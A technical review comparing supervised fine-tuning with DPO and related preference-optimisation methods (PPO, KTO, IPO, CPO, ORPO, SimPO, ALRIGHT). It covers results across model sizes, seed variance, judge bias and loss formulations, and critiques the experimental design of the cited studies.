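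Scores vary with the random seed even when the settings are fixed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports three runs per method for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. SFT scored between 53.9% and 55.2%, and DPO between 48.2% and 49.6%. With this much variation, it takes about five runs of each method for a 1-point difference between them to be twice its standard error. A larger model doesn't guarantee steadier results, since two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Fixing a bug in the code that samples the training data changed the 1.5-billion-parameter DPO score by more than the spread between seeds, lowering it from 51.2% to an average of 49.1%.

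Each seed should go through both stages, because random variation in an SFT run carries over to the DPO model trained from it. One can then compare each DPO model with the SFT model it started from.

When the output is text, the judge must not be the model that labelled the preference pairs or a reward model trained on them. The judge should be shown the two responses in random order, and the write-up should include the judge's prompt and the lengths of the responses. On 500 test prompts, a win rate near 60% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

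### The original DPO experiments

Of the three tasks that Rafailov and colleagues used, only the Reddit summaries came with a check by people.

#### Film reviews

A policy can usually gain reward by moving further from its reference model, so Rafailov and colleagues compared methods by the reward they earned at a given KL divergence. They did 22 runs with GPT-2-large, using four values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and four target divergences from 3 to 12 for PPO, and scored each policy every 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every divergence, even when PPO could use the true classifier score, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain why PPO did worse.

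This is good evidence about optimisation, although DPO and PPO were run only once per setting. The classifier that labelled the pairs also scored the results, which is appropriate for this task but can't show whether the reviews improved in any other respect.

#### Reddit summaries

For summaries, the methods started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred the DPO summaries to the posters' own about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. At high temperatures, PPO's performance could fall to that of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's declined much less.

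Further SFT on the chosen summaries brought no significant improvement. This run serves as a control for DPO, though Rafailov and colleagues don't say whether they matched the compute of the two. Imitating better summaries was not enough to explain DPO's gain, so the rejected summaries probably mattered.

DPO also outperformed PPO on news articles, which neither policy had been fine-tuned to summarise. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time.

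Rafailov and colleagues then asked people to compare three sets of summaries with those of PPO at temperature 0:

| Judge | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, prompt that also asks which summary is more concise | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| Number of human responses | 272 | 122 | 199 |

Whether DPO or PPO scores higher depends on the wording of the judge's prompt. Under the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so Rafailov and colleagues used the other prompt for their main results. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of the DPO comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another (65%).

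The SFT column is the most relevant to what a preference stage adds. People chose the SFT summary over PPO's 43% of the time, but GPT-4 chose it only 32% of the time even with the better prompt, so GPT-4's judgments may overstate the benefit of the preference stage. With 122 responses, the human figure is just 1.6 standard errors below a tie.

Nobody in this check compared DPO with SFT directly, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives an estimate. If DPO beats PPO 58% of the time and SFT beats PPO 43% of the time, DPO should beat SFT about 65% of the time. GPT-4's figures imply 71%. The formula can be tested in one case, and it works well there. DPO's 61% win rate and PPO's 57% against the same posters' summaries imply that DPO beats PPO 54% of the time, which matches the result of GPT-4's direct comparison.

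#### Dialogue

The dialogue experiment used Pythia 2.8B and is closest to what a small study would run. After SFT on the chosen replies, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies in the test data, as judged by GPT-4, and it roughly matched the best of 128 replies from the SFT model.

The evidence for dialogue is weaker than for summaries. The human check covered no dialogues, and the comparison included neither a continued-SFT control nor PPO results. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO-trained Pythia of about 6 billion parameters but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia 2.8B, so they treated the best of 128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

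Luo and colleagues trained an ordinary DPO baseline on the same model and task. It too beat the chosen replies, and it won about 70% of comparisons with its SFT model, which supports the main result.

### GPT-2 with 124 million parameters

Feng and Yang asked a similar question at a much smaller scale. Their two tasks, paraphrase detection and sonnet continuation, also appear in the default project of Stanford's CS 224N, where students build GPT-2.

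#### Paraphrase detection

| Training | SFT epochs | DPO epochs | Best checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10 | 0 | SFT epoch 9 | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 0 | 10 | DPO epoch 7 | 89.46% |
| Early switch to DPO | 3 | 10 | DPO epoch 9 | 89.77% |
| Late switch to DPO | 9 | 6 | DPO epoch 5 | 90.05% |

The late switch scored 0.18 percentage points higher, a difference of about 73 of the 40,430 development questions. Whether chance could explain this difference depends on how often the two models give different answers. If they differ on 3% of the questions, the standard error of the difference is about 35 questions; if they differ on 6%, it is about 49. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, which is unknown because Feng and Yang ran each strategy only once. They also picked the best checkpoint using the same questions on which they reported accuracy.

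Their search for DPO settings casts further doubt on the gain. Every run started from the SFT checkpoint, which had 89.87% accuracy, and the best run reached only 89.75%. The same β and learning rate later produced 90.05% in the main comparison. That later run may have been longer, but the 0.30-point difference between the two results is larger than the gain attributed to DPO.

The late switch also had 15 epochs in total, compared with 10 for SFT alone. More SFT at the same learning rate might not have helped, since accuracy peaked at epoch 9. But DPO used a rate of 5e-6, half the lowest SFT rate that Feng and Yang list for this task. Lowering the rate at the end of training can bring a small improvement even without DPO. Running six more epochs of SFT at 5e-6 would test this and take about 40 minutes on their hardware.

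DPO could also teach the model little here, because the pairs only restate the class labels. Suppose 80% of the question pairs of a certain kind are paraphrases. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives "paraphrase" a probability of 80%, which is a lead of 1.39 in log-probability over the other label. The printed DPO loss multiplies this lead by β, so with β = 0.2 the loss is lowest at a lead of 6.93, or a probability of 99.9%. The model becomes far more confident but gives the same answer, so a perfectly trained classifier would have the same accuracy under either loss.

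The loss printed in the paper has no reference model. This may be a simplification, so anyone building on the study should check the code. A reference term would shift the best lead by the reference model's own lead, which would rarely change the answer.

Other choices made more difference than adding DPO:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 283,000 training examples instead of 28,300 | 83.9% | 88.7% |
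| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, SFT only | 87.70% | 89.87% |
| DPO after SFT, with LoRA | 87.70% | 88.48% |
| DPO after SFT, with full fine-tuning | 89.87% | 90.05% |

The advantage of full fine-tuning over LoRA is more than ten times DPO's gain with full fine-tuning. This advantage over LoRA is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain because Feng and Yang list only one learning rate for LoRA. Their comparison of LoRA ranks, which set the size of its added matrices, also changed the scale of the update. LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank, and they kept α at 16, so the multiplier fell from 4 at rank 4 to 1 at rank 16. Rank 16 did worst, possibly because of its smaller multiplier.

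#### Sonnets

For sonnets, Shakespeare's continuation was the chosen response and a model sample was the rejected one. The score is chrF, which measures the overlap in short character sequences between the generated text and the original, from 0 to 100.

| Pairs for DPO | Number of pairs | Best score after DPO | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same poems as in SFT | 97 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| Poems kept out of SFT | 65 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
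| Poems kept out of SFT, five rejected samples each | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

Random sampling alone produces differences of this size. Feng and Yang generated continuations from their best SFT checkpoint with 20 sampling seeds, and the scores ranged from 41.20 to 42.42, with a mean of 41.86 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The best DPO score is only 0.08 above that mean. Only the sampling seed changed between runs, so this spread doesn't show how much the result would vary if the model were trained again.

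Subtracting the gains from the final scores gives 41.75 for SFT on all 131 poems and 41.46 for SFT on half of them. DPO on the other half raised the 41.46 to 41.74, so using that half for SFT instead would have worked just as well, without a second stage.

Character overlap is also a poor measure of how good a continuation is, and there were only 12 development poems. The sample that Feng and Yang print adds little evidence. They present it as a continuation of Sonnet 132, but it opens with the first three lines of Sonnet 145, which were presumably its prompt. One of the words they credit to the model's sense of style, "languished", comes from those lines.

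An epoch takes about 0.7 seconds, so repeating the training for a total of 20 runs, each with 30 SFT and 8 DPO epochs, would take around nine minutes. Feng and Yang suggest that preference tuning becomes effective only with enough model capacity and data. That may be true, but they tested only one model size, and the sonnet sets are too small to show a trend.

### Dividing a data budget

The evidence that very small datasets favour SFT is stronger. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) asked how to divide a fixed number of examples to be collected between demonstrations and preference pairs. Over more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs, they varied the total from 100 to 20,000 examples and the share used for SFT from none to all. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies, following instructions and solving school maths problems.

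With fewer than 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. With more data, a mixture of demonstrations and preference pairs worked best, and the best share for preference pairs tended to grow with the total. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 pairs) did about as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs).

This design compares the methods on equal amounts of data but not equal compute, because training on a preference pair takes more compute than training on a demonstration. It also gives SFT new demonstrations, while continued SFT only reuses the chosen responses. It therefore suits a team that hasn't collected its data yet, while the continued-SFT control suits a team that already has preference pairs.

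Comparing budgets by number of examples treats demonstrations and preference pairs as equally expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce data for the maths task, at a cost of $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label. At those prices, the same money buys about twice as many labels as demonstrations, which makes pairs even more attractive. The price ratio could be quite different for human annotation.

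The main results come from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, trained with LoRA, and further runs used models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The threshold of 1,000 examples is a useful guide for Pythia but could well be higher for a base model that needs more demonstrations to learn a task.

### Three sizes of Pythia

Huang and colleagues trained reward models at three sizes of Pythia, with four seeds per size. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs as agreement with the human label.

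| Test | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of Reddit summaries | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Pairs of news summaries | 62.7% | 66.5% | 68.6% |
| Reddit pairs rated 1 | 69.3% | 75.8% | 79.5% |
| Reddit pairs rated 9 | 69.4% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| Reddit pairs rated 4 | 58.0% | 56.2% | 58.9% |
| Reddit pairs rated 6 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 58.1% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

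Overall accuracy on Reddit pairs rises by 4 points from 1B to 2.8B parameters and by another 2 points from 2.8B to 6.9B. The standard deviation between seeds is at most 0.4 points, so seed variation is unlikely to explain either gain. The models do nearly as well on news summaries, which they were not trained on.

Huang and colleagues read the labellers' ratings in the middle rows as confidence, with 1 the lowest, and are puzzled that accuracy is high for the least confident choices. A simpler reading is that the scale runs from a strong preference for one summary at 1 to a strong preference for the other at 9, with a tie at 5. The results are nearly symmetric around 5, and the table has no row for 5, as one would expect if ties were left out.

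On that reading, a larger model mostly improves accuracy on the clear cases. From 1B to 6.9B, accuracy rises by 7 to 10 points where the labeller had a strong preference and by 1 to 2 points where the choice was close. Close pairs may contain little that any model could learn, so it makes sense to report accuracy on clear pairs separately when comparing model sizes.

The composition of the test set can affect a reward model's measured accuracy more than model size does. At 1B parameters, accuracy ranges from 51% on one batch of labels to 77% on another, so reward models are comparable only when tested on the same pairs.

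Agreement with GPT-3.5 rises by more than 30 points from 1B to 2.8B, while agreement with people rises by only 4. Size alone is unlikely to explain such a large rise. All three sizes used the same learning rate, so some of the difference may come from a rate that suits the 1B model poorly.

The policies also improved with size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9B policy's summaries beat the posters' own nearly 80% of the time, while two 1B policies won less than 20% of the time because they were over-optimised. These win rates are for policies trained with PPO. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models to compare accuracy on pairs, so the win rates don't show how DPO's benefit grows with size.

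Length accounts for part of the PPO result, because the PPO summaries were generally longer than the SFT ones and longer summaries won more often. PPO still beat SFT when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length. PPO also used far more compute than SFT, and the comparison included no control model that continued SFT.

Other published runs don't fill the gap for DPO. Song and colleagues measured DPO win rates for Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, but these shouldn't be joined in one curve with the 61% for GPT-J 6B, because that figure comes from a different model family and a different team, which used its own SFT model and sampling settings.

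### From 4 to 27 billion parameters

In much newer models, the contributions of the two stages can shift with size. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained three Qwen models to solve reasoning problems with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at the same time. Each model translates a problem into constraints, runs Z3, corrects mistakes and answers.

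The demonstrations came from a larger model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash. SFT used attempts that reached the right answer with meaningful use of Z3, and DPO contrasted these with failed or poorly supported attempts. The starting models, which Ganguly and colleagues call "base", could already follow instructions and use tools, unlike a base Pythia.

Each model tried 7,254 problems four times:

| Model | Stage | Correct, average attempt | Correct at least once | Correct all four times |
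|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Start | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| 4B | SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| 4B | SFT and DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| 9B | Start | 94.8% | 99.4% | 85.8% |
| 9B | SFT | 97.2% | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| 9B | SFT and DPO | 97.7% | 99.8% | 93.4% |
| 27B | Start | 99.1% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
| 27B | SFT | 98.9% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 27B | SFT and DPO | 99.5% | 100.0% | 98.6% |

The last column shows the largest improvements. Even the 4B starting model could solve nearly every problem at least once, so training mainly made success more consistent. One would expect this effect from a stage that makes the model's existing good responses more likely, but at 4B and 9B most of it came from SFT.

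SFT added 25 points to the last column at 4B and 6.5 at 9B, but subtracted 0.6 at 27B. The demonstrations may have been worse than what the largest model could already do. On AR-LSAT, a set of logic puzzles from law school admission tests, the 27B starting model solved 78.5% of the problems in all four attempts. The model that wrote the demonstrations solved 48.4% of its training problems from the same source in all three attempts. Filtering removed its failures, but the remaining solutions could still be clumsier than the 27B model's own.

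DPO's contribution to the last column varied much less, at 2.5, 1.1 and 1.5 points. The two larger models had little room to improve, so the share of errors removed is a more useful measure. On the average attempt, DPO removed about a quarter of the errors left after SFT at 4B, a fifth at 9B and half at 27B. DPO also shortened the solutions. The 27B model's average attempt took 9,510 tokens before SFT, 7,920 after SFT and 6,780 after DPO.

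The gain depends on which benchmarks are included. Ganguly and colleagues separately averaged over the datasets shared by both checkpoints and found that DPO raised the 4B model's all-four rate by only 0.8 points. If this average covered the same benchmarks as the pooled gain of 2.5 points, the two figures should be close, because all but one of the 37 benchmarks contribute 200 problems each.

This is the only study of model size here with a continued-SFT control at matched compute. The control covers the 4B model on 1,000 problems from five hard benchmarks.

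| Training | Correct, average attempt | Correct at least once | Correct all four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% |

More SFT improved consistency about as much as DPO did. DPO scored 1.2 points higher on the average attempt and 1.8 points higher on solving a problem at least once, but each model's percentages have standard errors of roughly 1.5 points. Without the extra SFT as a control, the whole 3-point rise in the last column would have looked like an effect of preferences.

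These results are more objective than win rates because the problems have known answers. But they come from one training run per model and stage, so differences of a point or less could change with another seed.

### Which results carry over to other sizes

Results that depend mainly on the data are the most likely to stay about the same in larger models. Accuracy on close Reddit pairs stays between 56% and 59% from Pythia 1B to 6.9B, and using a larger model does not make the labels less noisy. An accuracy of about 58% on these pairs at 410M is therefore no reason to expect much more at 6.9B.

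DPO improved on the SFT model it started from, at least when there was enough preference data, both on dialogues with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and on Z3 problems with models of three sizes up to 27 billion parameters. The size of the improvement doesn't generalise across these settings. A 70% win rate can't be compared directly with a 1-point gain in accuracy, and even the Z3 gains, which are measured on the same scale, show no steady trend across model sizes.

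Reward models also improve with size, and that trend should continue, but the gains shrink as the models grow. A linear extrapolation from the 1B and 2.8B models would overestimate the performance of the 6.9B model.

The ranking of methods may not carry over at all. On GSM8K, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* reports these gains:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.2 points | 0.6 points |
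| DPO | 17.9 points | 8.0 points |
| SimPO | about 7.5 points | 10.0 points |

SFT was the best of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion, while SimPO rose in the ranking. Someone who tested only the smaller model would have picked the wrong method for the larger one. Size may not be the only cause. At 3 billion parameters, with full fine-tuning, SFT reached only 18.4%, a third of its score at 1.5 billion, so the training set-up or the models must have differed in other ways too.

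The gain from SFT shrinks as models get larger, which matches the Z3 results. In both cases, this is probably because a model learns less from demonstrations of a task it can already do, and larger models are more likely to be able to do it. The pattern could be weaker for base Pythia models, because even the 12B model had no instruction training. A result from Pythia 1B is therefore a better guide to Pythia 6.9B than to a recent 7-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions.

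Researchers can test whether the better method changes with model size by running SFT, continued SFT and DPO on the same pairs at 410M, 1B and 2.8B. With five seeds per size, this takes 15 runs of the first stage and 30 short runs from the resulting models. If DPO beats continued SFT at all three sizes, it will probably do so at 6.9B as well. If the better method differs between sizes, even the direction of the difference is unsafe to extrapolate, and researchers have to run the comparison at the size they plan to use.

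## Skipping, merging or alternating the stages

Nearly every comparison so far used SFT followed by DPO. Researchers have also skipped SFT, combined both stages in a single loss, or alternated between them during one run.

### Leaving out the supervised stage

#### GPT-2 summaries

The GPT-2 experiment described at the start is the earliest test. Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO for summarisation both from the pretrained model and from the same model after one epoch of SFT on human-written summaries. The table gives the average ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the human summary.

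| Source of the summary | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| SFT | 11.9 | 31.1 |
| PPO without SFT | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| SFT, then PPO | 12.5 | 31.6 |
| First three sentences of the text | 11.8 | 31.6 |

By this measure, PPO without SFT does worse than SFT alone, and combining the two stages does best. Labellers, however, preferred PPO without SFT, nearly as often on news (74%) as on Reddit posts (80%).

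But the same labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to either model's summaries. On Reddit posts, those sentences won 55% of comparisons with PPO alone and 75% with the two-stage model. They also beat the human summaries 97% of the time. Copying three sentences takes no training, so the labellers' preference for it is another reason not to count their choices against SFT.

The set-up also removed some of the need for SFT. Every prompt ended with "TL;DR:", and Ziegler and colleagues cut the summaries they showed to labellers at a line break between tokens 55 and 75, so the policy never had to learn when a short summary is complete. During PPO, a summary without such a break got a fixed score of −1.

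#### Feedback on single responses

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derived it from a theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Let r be the implicit reward from DPO, and let z be β times the KL divergence between policy and reference model. With equal weight on both kinds of response, the losses are

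desirable response: 1 − σ(r − z)

undesirable response: 1 − σ(z − r)

Ethayarajh and colleagues report that a sufficiently good pretrained model can skip SFT and go straight to KTO without losing quality, whereas DPO always needs SFT for the best results. KTO still needs a reference model, which is the base model if there was no SFT.

The condition matters for small models, and their Pythia runs suggest that Pythia doesn't meet it. Before introducing KTO, they compared DPO and three other losses on Pythia models from 1.4B to 12B and Llama models from 7B to 30B. They trained on the helpful and harmless dialogues and two other preference datasets, then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the responses used as SFT targets. Up to 7 billion parameters, the preference stage added almost nothing to SFT. Only the 13B and 30B Llama models matched the SFT targets. If nearly all of a Pythia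 model's improvement comes from SFT, skipping SFT is a poor choice.

This result does not fit easily with the gain that Rafailov and colleagues measured for DPO on Pythia 2.8B. The two studies used different training data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues used the same settings for all models except for method-specific hyperparameters. They also took the SFT targets from the chosen responses, and they expect larger gains when the SFT data are less similar to the preference data.

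#### Four losses on Mistral 7B

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with four preference losses, with and without earlier SFT on 200,000 conversations. Besides DPO and KTO, they tried two other losses:

- IPO compares the same two log-ratios as DPO, but aims for a fixed gap between them instead of an ever larger one.
- CPO drops the reference model and adds the SFT loss on the chosen response.

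On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers from 0 to 10, DPO and IPO did poorly without SFT, while KTO and CPO scored about the same with or without it.

The shape of the losses probably explains this split. A policy can reduce the DPO and IPO losses just by making the rejected response less likely. Suppose β = 0.1 and the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 40 while the chosen response's has not changed. DPO's gradient on the chosen response has then shrunk to 4% of its initial size. KTO's is still at full size, ignoring changes in z, because it depends on the chosen response's own log-ratio. CPO goes further by including the ordinary SFT loss as its second term, so the CPO run without a separate supervised stage merged the two stages rather than skipping one.

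Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, point the other way:

| Start | DPO | KTO | IPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Mistral 7B | 63.1% | 62.3% | 62.4% | 62.6% |
| After SFT | 59.9% | 59.5% | 59.9% | 59.1% |

SFT alone scored 60.9% on MMLU. Preference optimisation after SFT lowered the score by one or two points with all four losses, while skipping SFT gave scores about three points higher. Answering multiple-choice questions takes little conversational skill, so a model can do well on MMLU and still be poor at dialogue. A researcher who measures only multiple-choice accuracy could easily conclude that SFT does harm.

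#### A student project

A student project for a Stanford course tried DPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model close in size to Pythia 410M, with and without SFT first. It measured how often the model gave the chosen response the higher probability in UltraFeedback test pairs. DPO lowered this score in both cases, from 52.55% to 46.85% when applied to the original model and from 52.20% to 51.05% when applied after SFT. The project cut every sequence at 256 tokens, including the prompt, and its write-up lists bugs as a possible cause of the poor result. The student took the higher final score with SFT as proof that SFT helps, but the comparison is weak evidence for that because DPO didn't work in either case.

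#### Tasks that might do without SFT

SFT is easiest to skip when the base model already attempts the task and doesn't need to learn where to end its response. Both conditions hold for film reviews, where the experimenter can fix the length, and for classification, where DPO alone on GPT-2 124M came within half a point of SFT. Reddit summaries are a borderline case, because a base Pythia model would still have to learn where to end them.

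Skipping SFT is least suitable for dialogue with GPT-2 or Pythia. Starting from a released instruction-tuned model doesn't skip SFT, because the model's developer has already done it.

### Merging the stages into one loss

#### ORPO

*ORPO* (2024) starts from the problem that SFT on chosen responses also makes the rejected ones more likely. The two responses share a topic, a format and often much of their wording, and the SFT loss has no term that lowers the probability of the rejected one. But Ren and Sutherland found that a long supervised stage eventually makes rejected responses less likely.

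ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) therefore adds a penalty to the SFT loss and trains the base model in a single stage. Let p(y | x) be the average probability per token of a response, computed by averaging the log-probabilities and taking the exponential. Its odds are p / (1 − p), and the loss on a pair is

ORPO loss = − log p(y⁺ | x) − λ log σ( log [odds(y⁺ | x) / odds(y⁻ | x)] )

The first term is SFT on the chosen response, averaged over tokens. The second shrinks as the odds of the chosen response grow relative to those of the rejected one. The coefficient λ sets the balance, here with an illustrative value of 0.1:

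| Change | p(chosen) | p(rejected) | SFT term | Odds term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.744 |
| Rejected response half as likely per token | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.715 |
| Chosen response slightly more likely | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.598 | 0.435 | 0.641 |

A small rise in the likelihood of the chosen response lowers the total loss more than a large fall in the likelihood of the rejected one. At this λ, ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild correction. That protects the chosen response from likelihood displacement, but the model also learns to imitate every chosen response, including weak ones such as the evasive reply about the Civil Rights Movement. With the two-stage pipeline, a study can take its demonstrations from a better source.

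*ORPO* reports that a reward model preferred ORPO's outputs to those of SFT and reinforcement learning at every model size, and that ORPO's win rate against DPO grew with size. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO reached 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.32 on MT-Bench. However, a reward model is a weaker judge than people. If the advantage over DPO grows with size, it would also probably be small for Pythia 410M.

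Older attempts to combine the stages in one loss also give reason for caution. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two of them with DPO. Conditional SFT trains on good and bad responses, each marked with a control token for its quality, and uses the "good" token when generating. SLiC combines a language-modelling loss with a penalty that applies until the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. Neither beat DPO at any model size, though the differences were statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters upwards.

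#### SimPO keeps the supervised stage

SimPO often appears next to ORPO because neither uses a reference model, but SimPO doesn't merge the stages. In published comparisons it takes over from an SFT or instruction-tuned model, just as DPO does. Its loss, for responses of n⁺ and n⁻ tokens, is

SimPO loss = − log σ( (β/n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

SimPO's reward is the average log-probability per token times β, and its loss includes a target margin γ by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. According to *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), SimPO uses this reward because it ranks responses by the likelihood that guides generation, while DPO's implicit reward often ranks them differently. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, explains that dividing by length is meant to keep the model from drifting towards long, weak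 answers.

Dropping the reference model makes the starting point more important. DPO compares the policy with the SFT model on every stored response, whereas in SimPO only the initial weights, the learning rate and the length of the run keep the policy near that model. Starting SimPO from a base Pythia model would cause the same problem with off-task text as in DPO, without the limited protection of a reference model.

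With SimPO, you can't check for bugs by confirming that the loss on the first batch is 0.693, as you can with DPO, because the starting policy already gives the two responses different scores. The scale of β is also different. *SimPO* (2024) mentions that β = 10 worked better in some settings. On a 100-token response, that multiplies the total log-probability by 0.1, the same factor as DPO's usual β.

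DPO can use as little memory as SimPO if the reference model's forward passes run separately, as *SimPO* notes in a footnote. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities achieves this. The claim that SimPO consistently outperforms other methods needs testing on small models, because SimPO fell well behind DPO at 1.5 billion parameters in the earlier GSM8K comparison.

#### An SFT term in the DPO loss

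A smaller change keeps both stages and adds an SFT term to the second:

loss = DPO loss + α × SFT loss

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-o1 v2*, tried this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that they had first fine-tuned on long worked solutions. After plain DPO, the model often kept generating reasoning until it reached its length limit, without giving an answer. They then added several remedies one after another, so the table's rows are cumulative from the DPO row down. The figures are scores, with the share of problems left unanswered in brackets.

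| Training | MATH | Planning | English instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 51.4% (5.4%) | 12.4% (1.8%) | 76.6% (1.7%) |
| SFT, then DPO | 41.8% (31.8%) | 2.0% (93.6%) | 6.3% (90.9%) |
| Short solutions in the pairs | 28.0% (46.4%) | 6.8% (44.6%) | 44.7% (44.7%) |
| Conservative DPO | 48.6% (15.0%) | 4.4% (47.4%) | 66.4% (15.6%) |
| SFT term, α = 1 | 48.6% (8.6%) | 8.6% (9.0%) | 78.9% (1.9%) |
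| Mask on shared openings | 51.0% (5.8%) | 12.6% (10.2%) | 77.2% (1.9%) |

Conservative DPO assumes that a few labels are wrong, so its loss stops falling once the margin is large enough. The SFT term then cut unanswered planning problems from 47% to 9% and unanswered English instructions from 16% to 2%, which is good evidence that the term stabilises DPO. The evidence for DPO itself is much weaker, because the model with every remedy in place scored about the same on all three tests as it did after SFT alone. Most of the effort therefore went into repairing damage from the preference stage.

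The last row suggests how large the noise is. If two responses begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same log-probability in both and cancel in the DPO loss, so masking them does not change that loss. Unless the mask also changed the SFT term, the last two models differ only by chance, which would then explain gaps of two to four points.

Yin and colleagues recommend α = 1 after testing 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. All four values did far better than no SFT term on planning and instructions, but the differences between them were small and followed no clear pattern. MATH scores were highest at α = 0.5.

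A reported value of α means little unless readers know whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged over tokens. At the first step with β = 0.1, DPO pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response with a strength of 0.05. With α = 1, a summed SFT loss adds a push of 1, twenty times as strong, and the preference signal nearly disappears. An averaged loss adds 0.033 for a 30-token summary, which is comparable to DPO's push, but only 0.003 for a 300-token reply. For summaries with Pythia, it is reasonable to try an averaged loss with α between 0.5 and 2.

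### Alternating between the stages

#### Forgetting, and what the theorem proves

In the usual pipeline, nothing in preference optimisation maintains what supervised fine-tuning taught the model. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) measure this forgetting as the rise in fine-tuning loss during preference optimisation. They argue that DPO's regularisation towards the reference model can't prevent it, because the preference pairs and the demonstrations contain different kinds of text.

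They also prove a theorem. For some datasets, training on DPO and then on SFT leaves a weighted sum of the two losses above its minimum by an amount that never shrinks, however long both stages run. The proof needs a model with just one adjustable number θ, one preference pair and one demonstration:

DPO loss = log(1 + exp(θ/2 + 5))

SFT loss = log(1 + exp(−θ/2))

DPO lowers θ, and SFT raises it. With equal weights, the average loss is lowest at θ = −5, where both losses are 2.58. A long DPO stage takes θ below −10, and an equally long SFT stage then brings it back to 0 or higher. At θ = 0, the DPO loss is 5.01 and the SFT loss is 0.69, for an average of 2.85, and the average increases as θ rises further.

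The theorem is narrower than the title suggests, because it covers only DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. This order occurs in practice, for example when someone fine-tunes a released chat model on new demonstrations. A similar result may well hold for SFT followed by DPO, but this proof doesn't establish it, because the reference model would be different.

The theorem also shows only that bad cases exist, and in this one a single demonstration directly conflicts with a single preference pair. The result also depends on the two stages being equally long. θ passes the best compromise, −5, as it moves from below −10 to 0, so a shorter supervised stage would have stopped close to it.

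#### ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT

Fernando and colleagues propose two algorithms that work on both losses throughout one run. At each training step, ALRIGHT performs a DPO update on a batch of preference pairs with probability λ, and otherwise an SFT update on a batch of demonstrations. On average, the policy follows the weighted sum of both losses, although each step computes only one of them. Under the theorem's assumptions, the gap between ALRIGHT and the best compromise shrinks towards zero roughly as log T / √T over T steps. The guarantee relies on convex losses, such as those that arise when training only the model's output layer.

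MAXRIGHT replaces the random draw with a comparison:

1. Compute both losses on fresh batches.
2. Subtract from each the lowest value that a separate run on that loss alone reached.
3. Multiply the DPO gap by λ and the SFT gap by 1 − λ.
4. Update on whichever loss has the larger weighted gap.

Suppose λ is 0.5, the DPO loss is 0.60 with a best value of 0.40, and the SFT loss is 1.90 with a best value of 1.60. The weighted gaps are 0.10 for DPO and 0.15 for SFT, so the next update uses SFT, which has the larger gap. Evaluating both losses at every step is slow, so the main experiments did so only every ten steps and reused earlier values in between. When the losses were compared only every thousand steps, the model swung back and forth between the two objectives.

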